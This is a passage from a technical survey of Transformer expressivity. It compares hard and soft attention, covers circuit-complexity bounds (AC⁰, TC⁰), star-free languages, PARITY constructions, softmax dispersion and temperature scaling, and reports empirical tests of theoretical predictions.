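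A finite-state machine with two states also recognises the language of strings that contain only 1s, but for this language one hard-attention head is enough. The head gives every 0 a score of 1 and every 1 a score of 0. On 11011 it reads the 0 in the third position, and the network rejects the string. On 11111 all scores tie, so the head reads the 1 in the first position, and the network accepts.

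A single symbol can determine whether a string is in this language, so Hahn's argument doesn't rule it out. If a restriction fixes one position at 0, the string is not in the language, and the network can ignore every other position and still answer correctly. The method works only for languages in which fixing a small share of the symbols can't determine the answer. Besides PARITY, these include MAJORITY, since fixing 10% of the bits doesn't determine whether more than half are 1. They also include the language of correctly matched brackets, which Hahn uses as a simple model of nested structure in sentences.

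### Unique hard attention and constant-depth circuits

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, found a simpler and more general proof, which compares Transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Each circuit handles one input length, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for every length. The class AC⁰ contains the languages for which such a family exists with two properties:

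- Constant depth: the longest path from an input to the output has the same maximum length for all $n$.
- Polynomial size: the number of connections grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.

Hao and colleagues prove that every language a Transformer with unique hard attention can recognise is in AC⁰. The proof shows that, for an input of length $n$ and a fixed number of layers and heads, a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough to specify any vector. A function of $a \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{a \log_2 n} = n^a$ different inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can compute it by listing them all. The attention scores may be arbitrary real numbers, but unique hard attention uses only their order, so the circuit can replace each score with its rank.

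For each head, one part of the circuit looks up the score of every position, and another compares all pairs of scores. An AND gate for each position then checks whether that position's score is at least as high as all the others. A few more gates select the leftmost position with the highest score and copy its vector. All heads in a layer can run in parallel, so each Transformer layer adds only a fixed depth to the circuit.

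Transformers with unique hard attention can recognise only languages in AC⁰. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in AC⁰, so these Transformers can't recognise either one. Unlike Hahn's argument, this one also rules out every other language outside AC⁰. Lin and Barcelo report that these Transformers also can't recognise some languages in AC⁰.

Unique hard attention can do more than search for one symbol. Hao and colleagues give a two-layer Transformer that recognizes palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror position and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second layer, the last position attends to a recorded mismatch if there is one, and the Transformer then rejects the string. The first layer needs position encodings that include the length of the string.

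### Masked attention and star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved the exact result in the title for a more narrowly specified architecture. Their Transformers have no position encodings and use strict future masking, so each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself.

A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading the string once from left to right. The star-free languages are the regular languages definable from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set by joining strings end to end, "or" and "not", without an operator for "repeat any number of times". In effect, a machine that recognises a star-free language never has to count in a repeating cycle.

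The language made up of the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free despite the repetition, because it can be defined as the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The language of even-length strings containing only a's isn't star-free, because a machine that recognizes it has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. PARITY isn't star-free for the same reason.

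The proof that these Transformers recognise all star-free languages uses linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events and can define exactly the star-free languages. Its main operator is "since", as in "only b since #", which is true at a position if there was a # earlier and every symbol between that # and the position is b. One attention head can check this by reading the most recent earlier symbol that isn't b and testing whether it is #. The statement is true at the end of #bb#, where the head reads the first #, and false at the end of #ba#, where it reads a.

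Conversely, the Transformer can recognize only languages that this logic can define. Without position encodings, its vectors come from a finite set that is the same for all string lengths. Yang and colleagues use this fact to translate every such Transformer into a logical formula.

The exact result makes the effect of each design choice visible:

- Ordinary Transformers let a position attend to itself. If masking works this way, unique hard attention can't tell one symbol from several copies of it in a row, so it can no longer recognise the abab language.
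- Periodic position encodings add some cyclic counting, such as whether a string's length is even, but not PARITY.
- Adding layers always makes new languages recognisable. No fixed depth is enough for all star-free languages.

Yang and colleagues state plainly that their results don't apply to softmax attention.

### Leftmost and rightmost ties

Under future masking, how ties are broken changes which languages a Transformer can recognise. Yang and colleagues prove that Transformers using only rightmost tie-breaking can recognise all star-free languages. Jerad and colleagues prove that Transformers using only leftmost tie-breaking cannot recognise some of these languages, given strict future masking, no position encodings and fixed precision (a fixed number of bits for each number, whatever the string length).

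Rightmost and leftmost heads differ, for example, in whether they can always read the previous symbol. If all scores are equal, a rightmost head reads the position just before its own, while a leftmost head reads the first position in the string. A leftmost head can read the previous symbol only when the previous position is the first one with the highest score, which can't be true at every position.

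Rightmost heads can simulate leftmost ones in two steps. Suppose a leftmost head attends to the first 1, and there are 1s at positions 2, 5 and 7. The first step marks every position that has a 1 before it, which includes positions 5 and 7 but not 2. In the second step, a rightmost head attends to an unmarked position that contains a 1, and only position 2 qualifies.

When ties go to the leftmost position, the Transformers are equivalent to finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. They can't recognise the abab language, because its machine has to keep switching between expecting a and expecting b. Jerad and colleagues also combine their theorem with one by Li and Cotterell to show that, at fixed precision, Transformers with soft or average-hard attention recognise the same languages as those with leftmost unique hard attention. So in this setting, rightmost hard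 attention is more powerful than soft attention. A proof that hard attention can do something may therefore depend on a tie rule that soft attention can't reproduce.

### Average-hard attention can count

Average-hard attention can solve problems outside AC⁰ if its precision can grow with the length of the string. For example, it can solve MAJORITY by averaging over all positions. The circuit proof fails for average-hard attention because a head may average any subset of the positions. Hao and colleagues note that this makes the number of possible vectors exponentially larger, so bits proportional in number to $\log n$ are no longer enough to encode them.

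In the restricted model that Hao and colleagues define, which uses rational numbers and ordinary feed-forward networks, average-hard attention can also do everything that unique hard attention can. It imitates leftmost tie-breaking by subtracting a tiny amount from each score, with slightly more subtracted at each later position. The leftmost of the tied positions then has the highest score and receives all the attention.

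With suitable position encodings, average-hard attention can recognise PARITY too, as a result reported by Lin and Barcelo implies. A simple version takes two layers. Put a start token at position 0, and let $n$ be the number of tokens and $k$ the number of 1s. A head in the first layer averages over all tokens to get $k/n$. A head in the second layer gives position $i$ the score

$$2 \cdot \frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{i}{n} - \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^2$$

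which is highest at $i = k$. The head reads from that position whether its number is odd or even. For 10110, there are six tokens and three 1s. The scores at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 0.222, 0.250 and 0.222, so the head reads position 3 and finds that the count is odd.

*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that Transformers with average-hard attention and floating-point numbers recognise only languages in TC⁰. TC⁰ extends AC⁰ with gates that test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. It contains both MAJORITY and PARITY.

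| Attention | Conditions | Languages | PARITY | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any position encodings, no mask | Some of those in AC⁰ | No | No |
| Unique hard, rightmost ties | Strict future mask, no position encodings | All star-free languages and no others | No | No |
| Unique hard, leftmost ties | As above, with fixed precision | Some star-free languages | No | No |
| Average-hard | Position encodings, precision not fixed | Only languages in TC⁰ | Yes | Yes |

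Hahn's impossibility result doesn't hold for all forms of hard attention. It applies only when each head reads a single position, so it doesn't cover trained heads that spread their weight over many positions.

### What Hahn proves about soft attention

Hahn proves a weaker result for soft attention. If one symbol other than the last changes in an input of length $n$, the vector from which the network computes its answer changes by at most a constant divided by $n$.

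The proof starts from the size of the attention weights. If every score lies between $-A$ and $A$, no position can have a weight above

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)\,e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

Changing a symbol has a large effect on the vector at its own position, because each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Every other position gives the changed one an attention weight of at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, so the effect on those positions is of order $1/n$. In the next layer, a head also attends to many positions that have each changed by about $1/n$. The weighted average of these changes is still of order $1/n$, so the bound holds in every layer.

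Three assumptions are necessary. The number of layers can't grow with the input. The parameters and position encodings must stay bounded, since otherwise $A$ could grow. The other parts of the network must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

The constant can be large enough to make the bound irrelevant at ordinary input lengths. With scores between −1 and 1, one position among 1,000 can have at most 0.7% of the weight. With scores between −5 and 5, it can have up to 96%, although among a million positions the limit falls to about 2%.

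PARITY requires opposite answers for two strings that differ in one bit, but the bound implies that a soft-attention Transformer gives almost the same probabilities for both when the strings are long. Hahn shows that the cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to what actually follows, approaches chance level as strings get longer.

This result does not constrain accuracy. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 has perfect accuracy, even though its cross-entropy is barely better than chance. Hahn explains that stronger results are hard to obtain because a proof that soft attention can't evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a long-standing open problem about circuits.

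### A softmax Transformer for PARITY

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs by hand a two-layer softmax Transformer that recognizes PARITY, the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, with perfect accuracy. The input starts with a classification token at position 0, and the input length $n$ counts this token. The position encoding represents each position $i$ by $i/n$ and a mark for whether $i$ is odd or even.

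1. In the first layer, a head with equal scores averages over all positions and computes $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. It also computes $1/n$.
2. At every position, the feed-forward network compares $i/n$ with $k/n$. It outputs $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, the classification token has two heads. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. Both look for the value that marks position $k$, and the network subtracts the second result from the first.

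The result is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if it is even. When $n$ is even, it equals

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2 \tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. For odd $n$ the formula is more complicated, but the sign is still right.

For the string 10110 again, $n = 6$, $k = 3$ and $c = 1$. In the second layer, position 3 has a weight of 0.294 in the first head and 0.040 in the second. Multiplying the difference by the marked value, 1/6, gives $s = 0.042$, which the output layer turns into a probability of 0.511 for "odd". With 999 bits and an odd number of 1s, the probability is about 0.5000004. The answer is still correct, but its probability is very close to 1/2, as Hahn's bound predicts. Chiang and Cholak tested the construction on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no errors.

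The first layer averages over all positions, and the second spreads most of each head's weight over half of them, so neither concentrates on a few positions. If $c$ grows without limit, the second layer's heads become average-hard and $\tanh c$ approaches 1, so the construction still works. It fails under unique hard attention because no head can compute $k/n$. The proof that unique hard attention can't recognise PARITY therefore doesn't apply to soft attention, because it relies on a restriction that soft attention doesn't have.

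The low confidence is avoidable too. Layer normalisation, a standard part of Transformers, rescales each vector to a fixed variance. If it does so exactly, it turns even the smallest difference into one of fixed size, and Chiang and Cholak use this to bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. This doesn't contradict Hahn's bound, which assumes Lipschitz continuity, because exact normalisation isn't Lipschitz continuous. Actual implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Hahn's bound then applies again.

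Hahn's bound also covers tasks that don't involve counting. Chiang and Cholak's example is deciding whether a string starts with a 1, a task on which hard attention is stronger than soft attention. A unique hard head that can identify the first position retrieves its symbol exactly at every length. A soft head with bounded scores gives that position less weight as the string grows, so the model's confidence falls.

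One objection to the PARITY construction was that its position encoding $i/n$ depends on the input length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with three layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) removes it with a four-layer construction that also works when positions can't attend to later ones, as in language models. The position encodings in the four-layer construction include terms that grow as fast as $i^{10}$, so they don't meet Hahn's condition that the encodings stay bounded.

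These constructions show only that suitable parameters exist, and Chiang and Cholak couldn't train a Transformer to learn PARITY. According to Altabaa and colleagues, later work extended the TC⁰ upper bound from average-hard to softmax attention. When Lin and Barcelo wrote their survey in 2025, it was still an open question whether softmax Transformers can recognise everything that unique hard-attention Transformers can.

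## When soft attention can imitate hard attention

How closely a softmax head can copy a hard one depends on how far the top position's score leads the others and on how many others there are. For a whole Transformer, the match also depends on whether small errors grow from layer to layer.

### The score gap a head needs

Suppose one of $n$ visible positions has the highest score and all the others score at least $g$ less. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_{\text{top}}}$ gives

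$$\alpha_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(s_{\text{top}} - s_j)}} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

The inequality holds because each of the $n-1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-g}$. The two sides are equal if all the other positions score exactly $g$ below the top. The table shows the top weight in that case.

| Score gap | 100 positions | 1,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
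|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 15 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 20 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 | 0.998 |

A head with a gap of 10 is close to unique hard attention at 1,000 positions, but at a million, 98% of its weight goes to positions that would get none under hard attention. So a head that concentrates its weight at one length won't necessarily do so at a greater length.

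The gap needed for a fixed weight grows only with the logarithm of the length. For a weight of 0.99, it rises from about 11.5 at 1,000 positions to 18.4 at a million. Doubling the length adds about 0.69. Since a score is a product of a query and a key, making both about 26% longer would widen the gap enough to go from 1,000 positions to a million.

The formula describes the worst case for a given gap. If all 1,000 competitors score 2 below the top position, that position gets a weight of 0.007. If only one scores 2 below and the other 999 score 12 below, it gets 0.88. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the number of competitors at each distance from the top determines how much a head must multiply its scores to concentrate. According to its theory, earlier analyses disagreed about whether this factor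 should grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$ because they assumed different distributions of scores.

### Bounded scores spread out

The gap can't exceed the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, which we can call its spread $\delta$. If the spread stays below a fixed limit while the text gets longer, attention must eventually become diffuse. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, bound every weight from both sides:

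$$\frac{e^{-\delta/\tau}}{n} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{e^{\delta/\tau}}{n}$$

For a fixed spread and temperature $\tau$, all the weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Hahn's result about soft attention relies on a similar bound. Veličković and colleagues add a proof that the scores in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary are always bounded:

1. The input vectors come from a finite set, so they lie within a bounded region.
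2. Feedforward networks are continuous, so they map this region to another bounded region.
3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which can't lie outside the region that contains the values.
4. So the queries and keys in every layer stay within fixed limits at any text length, and so do their dot products.

The limit can be very high. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two Gemma language models on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. Across heads, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the 7-billion-parameter model, with an average of 5.82.

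With a spread of 5.69, no position among 4,000 can have more than 7% of the weight. With a spread of 14.78, one position could have 99.8% of the weight among 4,000 positions and 72% among a million. With a spread of 32.74, one position could have more than half the weight even among 100 trillion. So although all heads must eventually disperse, the sharpest ones might not do so at any length that people use.

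A larger spread requires larger query and key matrices or longer input vectors. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread is at most

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y \rVert \max_i \lVert x_i \rVert$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the two matrices can stretch a vector, $y$ is the vector that produces the query, and the $x_i$ are the vectors that produce the keys. Parameter growth during training can therefore widen the gaps, but a finished model has fixed parameters and has to use them at every length.

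### A head that has to find the maximum

To see the effect of length in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one softmax head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. The middle column of the table gives the network's accuracy on larger sets.

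| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax (%) | Adaptive temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

At 16,384 items, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention weights, which were sharp for small sets, had spread over many items.

Besides causing dispersion, a larger set makes the best items harder to tell apart. The average difference between the two highest priorities is about 0.06 in a set of 16 and 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. The network may then give the highest score to the wrong item, and hard attention would choose that item with certainty. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues advise against simply setting the temperature of a trained model to zero.

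They lower the temperature only as far as seems useful for each set of weights. The adaptive method first computes the ordinary softmax weights and their entropy $H$, then recomputes the weights at the temperature

$$\tau = \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

At an entropy of 2, for example, the temperature is about 0.48. To fit this formula, Veličković and colleagues took inputs on which the correct item had not received the highest score and found, for each input, the temperature that gave the correct item the most weight. If the formula gives a temperature above 1, the method leaves the weights unchanged.

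The last column of the table shows that adaptive temperature helps a little without any retraining. It works less well when simply added to a language model. In tests where Gemma 2B carried out standard algorithms, numbers often took up several tokens, so putting all the weight on one token was the wrong target. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the model with adaptive temperature, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all 30 algorithms. They stress that the method only delays dispersion.

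### Making the temperature depend on length

Lowering the temperature as the text gets longer can prevent dispersion. Suppose the gap is $g$ at every length and the head multiplies its scores by $c \ln n$. Each other position then has at most $e^{-gc\ln n} = n^{-cg}$ times the weight of the top position. Together they have at most $n^{1-cg}$ times its weight, which approaches zero as $n$ grows if $cg$ is greater than 1. With $cg = 2$, the top weight is at least 0.999 at 1,000 positions and 0.999999 at a million.

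Some practical models use this idea. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes "Scalable Softmax", which multiplies the scores by $\ln n$ and a number each head learns. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to softmax dispersion and studies the same scaling as a remedy. It also considers shortening the list of documents before the softmax, which reduces $n$ instead of raising the scores.

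Entmax, an alternative to softmax that can give weights of exactly zero, needs no such factor if the gap between the top score and the next highest is large enough. Vasylenko and colleagues derive a condition which implies that entmax with $a = 1.5$ gives a single top position all the weight, at any length, if this gap is at least 2.

Logarithmic scaling isn't always enough for softmax, because in many hard-attention constructions the score gap shrinks as the input grows. For example, the average-hard construction for PARITY described earlier gives position $k$ a score only $1/n^2$ higher than its neighbours. Unique hard attention picks the right position whenever the gap is above zero, but a softmax head would have to multiply these scores by more than $n^2$ to imitate it.

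### Correcting an approximate reading

Even with a large gap, a softmax head reads the other positions slightly. If the values can only be 0 or 1, the feedforward network after the head can remove this error completely. Suppose the top position has a weight above 2/3. If its value is 1, the head outputs more than 2/3, even if all the other values are 0. If its value is 0, the head outputs less than 1/3, even if all the others are 1. The following function turns either output into the exact value:

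$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(3x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(3x - 2)$$

ReLU, a standard part of feedforward networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A feedforward network can combine several ReLUs to round attention's outputs, so that 0.7 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0. The next layer then receives exact values, so errors don't build up when the rounding is repeated in every layer.

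A threshold of 2/3 requires a gap of only $\ln(2(n-1))$, or about 7.6 at 1,000 positions and 14.5 at a million. Any weight above one half would work with a steeper function. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang and colleagues) allows an error of one quarter. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose a temperature for this error when texts have a maximum length $N$. If the gap is $g$, a temperature of $g/\ln(8N)$ is low enough. For a gap of 1 and a maximum of 1,000 positions, that is about 0.11.

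The correction works for any fixed number of possible values, but more values require more weight on the top position. With ten evenly spaced values, the weight has to exceed 0.944 because neighbouring values are close together. If the number of possible values grows with the length of the text, the feedforward network has to grow too, because it needs a separate piece for each value. A head that computes the share of 1s in a string of length $n$ has this problem, since the share can take $n + 1$ values.

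### Simulating a whole Transformer

Yang and colleagues combine these methods to simulate whole classes of hard-attention Transformers with soft ones, and they want the same parameters to work at every input length. Hahn's bound makes this impossible if a later layer needs a clear 0 or 1, under its usual assumptions, which include bounded position encodings and a fixed temperature. Yang and colleagues therefore let either the temperature or the position encodings depend on the length.

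Their first result covers the masked Transformers with unique hard attention and no position encodings, which recognise the star-free languages. The main difficulty is breaking ties. If a hard head should read the rightmost of several tied positions, softmax would give them all the same weight. When the original scores $s_j$ are 0 or 1, the soft head can instead use

$$\hat{s}_j = 6n\left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right) = 6n\,s_j + 3j$$

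Each position now scores 3 more than an equally good position directly to its left. This bonus adds up to less than $3n$ across the text, so it can't outweigh the $6n$ that separates a good position from a bad one. If all positions tie, the weights fall by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, with each step to the left. The rightmost position then gets about 95% of the weight at any length, because distant positions add almost nothing to the total. In the general case, the chosen position gets at least 90%, which is enough for the feedforward correction.

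The factor $n$ can come from a temperature of $1/n$ or from a position encoding that contains $n$, which the head multiplies into its queries. When a model generates text and the final length is unknown, position $i$ can use $i^2$ instead.

The second result covers average-hard Transformers that a logic with counting can describe. This logic can compare counts and test whether a count is odd, so it can express MAJORITY and PARITY. The soft version turns averages into counts in the same way as the average-hard construction for PARITY, with an error small enough to correct.

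The third result applies to all average-hard Transformers. The soft version has the same parameters and differs only in its temperature, which depends on $\gamma(n)$, the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower one across strings of length $n$. This gap is positive for every $n$ because there are only finitely many strings of each length.

| Hard-attention Transformers | With a lower temperature | At ordinary temperature |
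|---|---|---|
| Masked, unique hard, no position encodings | Temperature $1/n$, bounded encodings | Encodings up to size $n$ |
| Average-hard, described by the counting logic | Temperature $1/n$, encodings up to size $n^2$ | Encodings up to size $n^3$ |
| Any average-hard | Temperature somewhat below $\gamma(n)$ | No general result |

The third result gives only an approximation, since the values may be arbitrary real numbers that a feedforward network can't round. Errors can therefore grow from layer to layer. If the vectors entering a layer have an error of at most $\epsilon$, then the error after it is at most

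$$K x \left( n e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x}{\tau}\,\epsilon \right)$$

where $K$ is a constant and $x$ limits the size of the input vectors. The first term is the new error from using softmax, and a lower temperature reduces it. The second is the old error, which a lower temperature increases. Suppose two positions should tie, but earlier errors have made their scores differ by 0.001. At a temperature of 0.01 the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48, close to the equal split of average-hard attention. At 0.0001, one position gets almost everything.

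The new error shrinks exponentially as the temperature $\tau$ falls, while the old error grows only in proportion to $1/\tau$. A low enough temperature in all layers therefore makes the final error as small as $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$. If the gap is $1/n^k$, as in most published constructions, and the input vectors grow no faster than a power of $n$, the scores must be multiplied by about $n^k \log n$. The constant in this estimate grows exponentially with the number of layers.

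Theorists often assume such a conversion without giving details. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) say that considering average-hard attention is "essentially without loss of generality". This is reasonable in their construction because the scores are whole numbers, so the gap is at least 1. Scaling the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length and the number of heads is enough. The same assumption would be much harder to defend for a construction whose gap shrinks like $1/n^3$.

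### What limited precision changes

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can make soft attention exactly hard. *The Transformer Cookbook* points out that if $e^{-g/\tau}$ is so small that it rounds to zero, softmax and average-hard attention give identical weights. In the usual 32-bit format, this takes a gap of roughly 90 to 100 after dividing by the temperature. The largest spread in the Gemma measurements was 33, so no position's weight would have rounded to zero.

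A position can also lose its effect at a smaller gap, because adding a very small number to a much larger running total may leave the total unchanged. This can happen at a gap of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 6 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) calls a head "sharp" if any position too weak to change the sum of the weights also leaves the weighted sum of the values unchanged. A head may fail to be sharp, since a position with a tiny weight and a large value could still change the output. The order of addition also matters, because many small numbers can add up if the computer adds them before a large one.

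Low precision can also break a construction by rounding away differences it needs. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, note that earlier hard-attention constructions for simulating Turing machines have gaps that shrink as a power of the length. Converting them to softmax would take unrealistically large parameters, and rounding can break them at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers.

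Brösamle and Eckstein keep the gaps between scores wide by writing each position's number in binary. If a head takes the dot product of two positions' codes, with the bits written as 1 and −1, an exact match scores highest and each wrong bit lowers the score by 2, however long the text is. A million positions need only 20 bits. They show that softmax Transformers of this kind can simulate Turing machines by writing out intermediate steps, and that bfloat16 rounding is harmless up to about $10^{38}$ positions. But the number of layers and the size of the vectors have to grow with the logarithm of the maximum length, so no single model covers all lengths.

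### What remains unproved

Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary softmax Transformers, with one set of parameters and a fixed temperature for all lengths, can recognise everything that hard-attention Transformers can. Yang and colleagues' results at ordinary temperature rely on position encodings that grow with the input. Hahn's bound limits a network's confidence, not its accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a simulation with bounded encodings. But nobody has found a general way to turn hard-attention Transformers into soft ones of this kind.

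The answer also depends on precision. In the fixed-precision setting of Jerad and colleagues, softmax Transformers are weaker than those with rightmost unique hard attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax Transformers can exactly reproduce the outputs of average-hard ones if the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Their theorem allows the temperature to depend on the length. It also allows a different model for each length, provided a simple algorithm can construct all of them. They write that it "remains unclear" whether one fixed softmax model could do the same.

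Svete and colleagues also find that softmax and average-hard families of Transformers recognise the same languages if the input includes enough filler symbols, which give the Transformer more positions to compute with. These languages are those in a version of AC⁰ when precision is fixed, and those in a version of TC⁰ when precision grows.

### Temperature in real models

Standard Transformers don't meet the conditions of Yang and colleagues' theorems, because their temperature doesn't fall with length and common position encodings are bounded. The tie-breaking construction would also need extreme scores. At 4,000 positions it uses a score spread of about 36,000, compared with at most 33 in the Gemma models. Even models that multiply their scores by $\ln n$ fall far short of multiplying them by $n$, since $\ln n$ is only 13.8 at a million positions. But up to some maximum length, a real head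 can imitate hard attention when one position clearly matches the query better than all others. A score gap of 14.5 is enough for a million positions if the values are discrete, and at least one Gemma head had a spread more than twice that.

A lower temperature can also improve ordinary language models. In *Learning to Focus*, Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) trained models with up to 9.5 billion parameters in two ways. In one, they multiplied the usual temperature by a fixed number below 1. In the other, each layer learned to compute its temperature from its input, within set limits. The table shows the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter models on seven common reasoning and language tests.

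| Attention | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard temperature | 55.83 |
| Fixed, 0.4 times the standard temperature | 58.02 |
| Learned | 56.71 |

The fixed version beat the standard model on all seven tests. The learned version did worse than the fixed one on six and worse than the standard model on three. Multiplying the temperature by 0.4 makes every gap between scores 2.5 times larger. A position that leads all others by 4 gets at least half the weight among up to 55 positions, while a lead of 10 is enough for about 22,000. But the factor is the same at every length, so attention still disperses once the text is long enough.

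Ram and colleagues needed the limits on the learned temperature because without them it drifted too far and performance fell. The standard temperature in these models is 11.3, and the best lower limit they tried was 5. Setting the limit below 5 could reduce accuracy considerably, which they attribute to attention so sharp that it restricts what each layer can select.

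## Whether conclusions from hard attention hold for trained Transformers

People draw three different conclusions from the finding that trained attention is concentrated: that real models can do whatever hard-attention constructions do, that they can't do anything hard attention can't, or that describing a head as hard attention explains what the head does. Each inference needs a further premise that attention weights alone don't establish.

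### What each inference requires

A hard-attention construction shows what trained models can do only if soft attention can imitate it and training finds suitable parameters.

An impossibility theorem about hard attention limits a trained network only if the network can't use operations that hard attention lacks, such as averaging over many positions. Showing that most heads concentrate their attention isn't enough to establish this, because a network with ten sharp heads and one broad head can still count with the broad one.

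Describing a single head as if it used hard attention, such as "this head copies the previous token", explains its behaviour only if the head's output depends mainly on that token. In the experiments that removed low-weight positions from attention in language models, those positions often mattered as a group.

The conclusions about what models can and can't do concern whole networks, so researchers can test them by training Transformers on tasks where the theory makes a prediction.

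### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues ran such a test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out whether each of seven theories predicts that a task is easy or hard for Transformers, and proved new results where the literature had no answer. Three of the theories assume hard attention:

- Star-free theory predicts that a task is easy if it corresponds to a star-free language.
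- AC⁰ theory predicts that a task is easy if constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it.
- BAPO, short for "bounded attention prefix oracle", splits the input in two. A task is easy if the second part needs only a fixed-size summary of the first part and a fixed number of tokens from it.

The other four theories model attention differently. TC⁰ theory adds gates that can count. MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines that exchange limited messages over a fixed number of rounds. C-RASP allows attention only as an equal average over earlier positions. Sensitivity theory concerns what Transformers can learn through training.

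The 19 tasks include MAJORITY, PARITY, binary addition, bracket matching, looking up a symbol by its position and finding paths in graphs. Altabaa and colleagues tested them in three ways:

1. They trained four-layer softmax Transformers separately at each input size from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five random starting points. A task counted as easy if at least one run scored 90% at size 256. For most tasks they rescaled accuracy so that always giving the most common answer scores zero.
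2. They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested the same models on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine position encodings.
3. They gave the tasks to five older language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off and inputs of up to 128 items.

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The first two number columns split the first test's results into the 8 tasks the models learned and the 11 they didn't. The last row shows the score for predicting "hard" every time.

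| Theory | Learned (of 8) | Not learned (of 11) | Total (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 6 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 7 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 7 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 6 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Always "hard" | 0 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Sensitivity is missing from the table because it applies to only nine of the tasks. Its predictions were correct for six of the nine in the first test.

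### Where hard attention predicts too little

All three hard-attention theories predict that MAJORITY is hard, but the small Transformers learned it, and some still scored at least 90% on strings eight times as long as any in training. An impossibility result for hard attention clearly doesn't carry over here. Soft attention can average over the whole string, and trained models learn to do so.

The evidence from bracket matching with unlimited nesting depth is less clear. With one type of bracket, the task requires counting, so the hard-attention theories rule it out. Models trained separately at each size solved it only up to size 64, which agrees with these theories. But in the test on longer inputs, one model trained on sizes up to 32 kept working up to size 256. Only one of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding produced such a model, and only from one of its five starting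 points.

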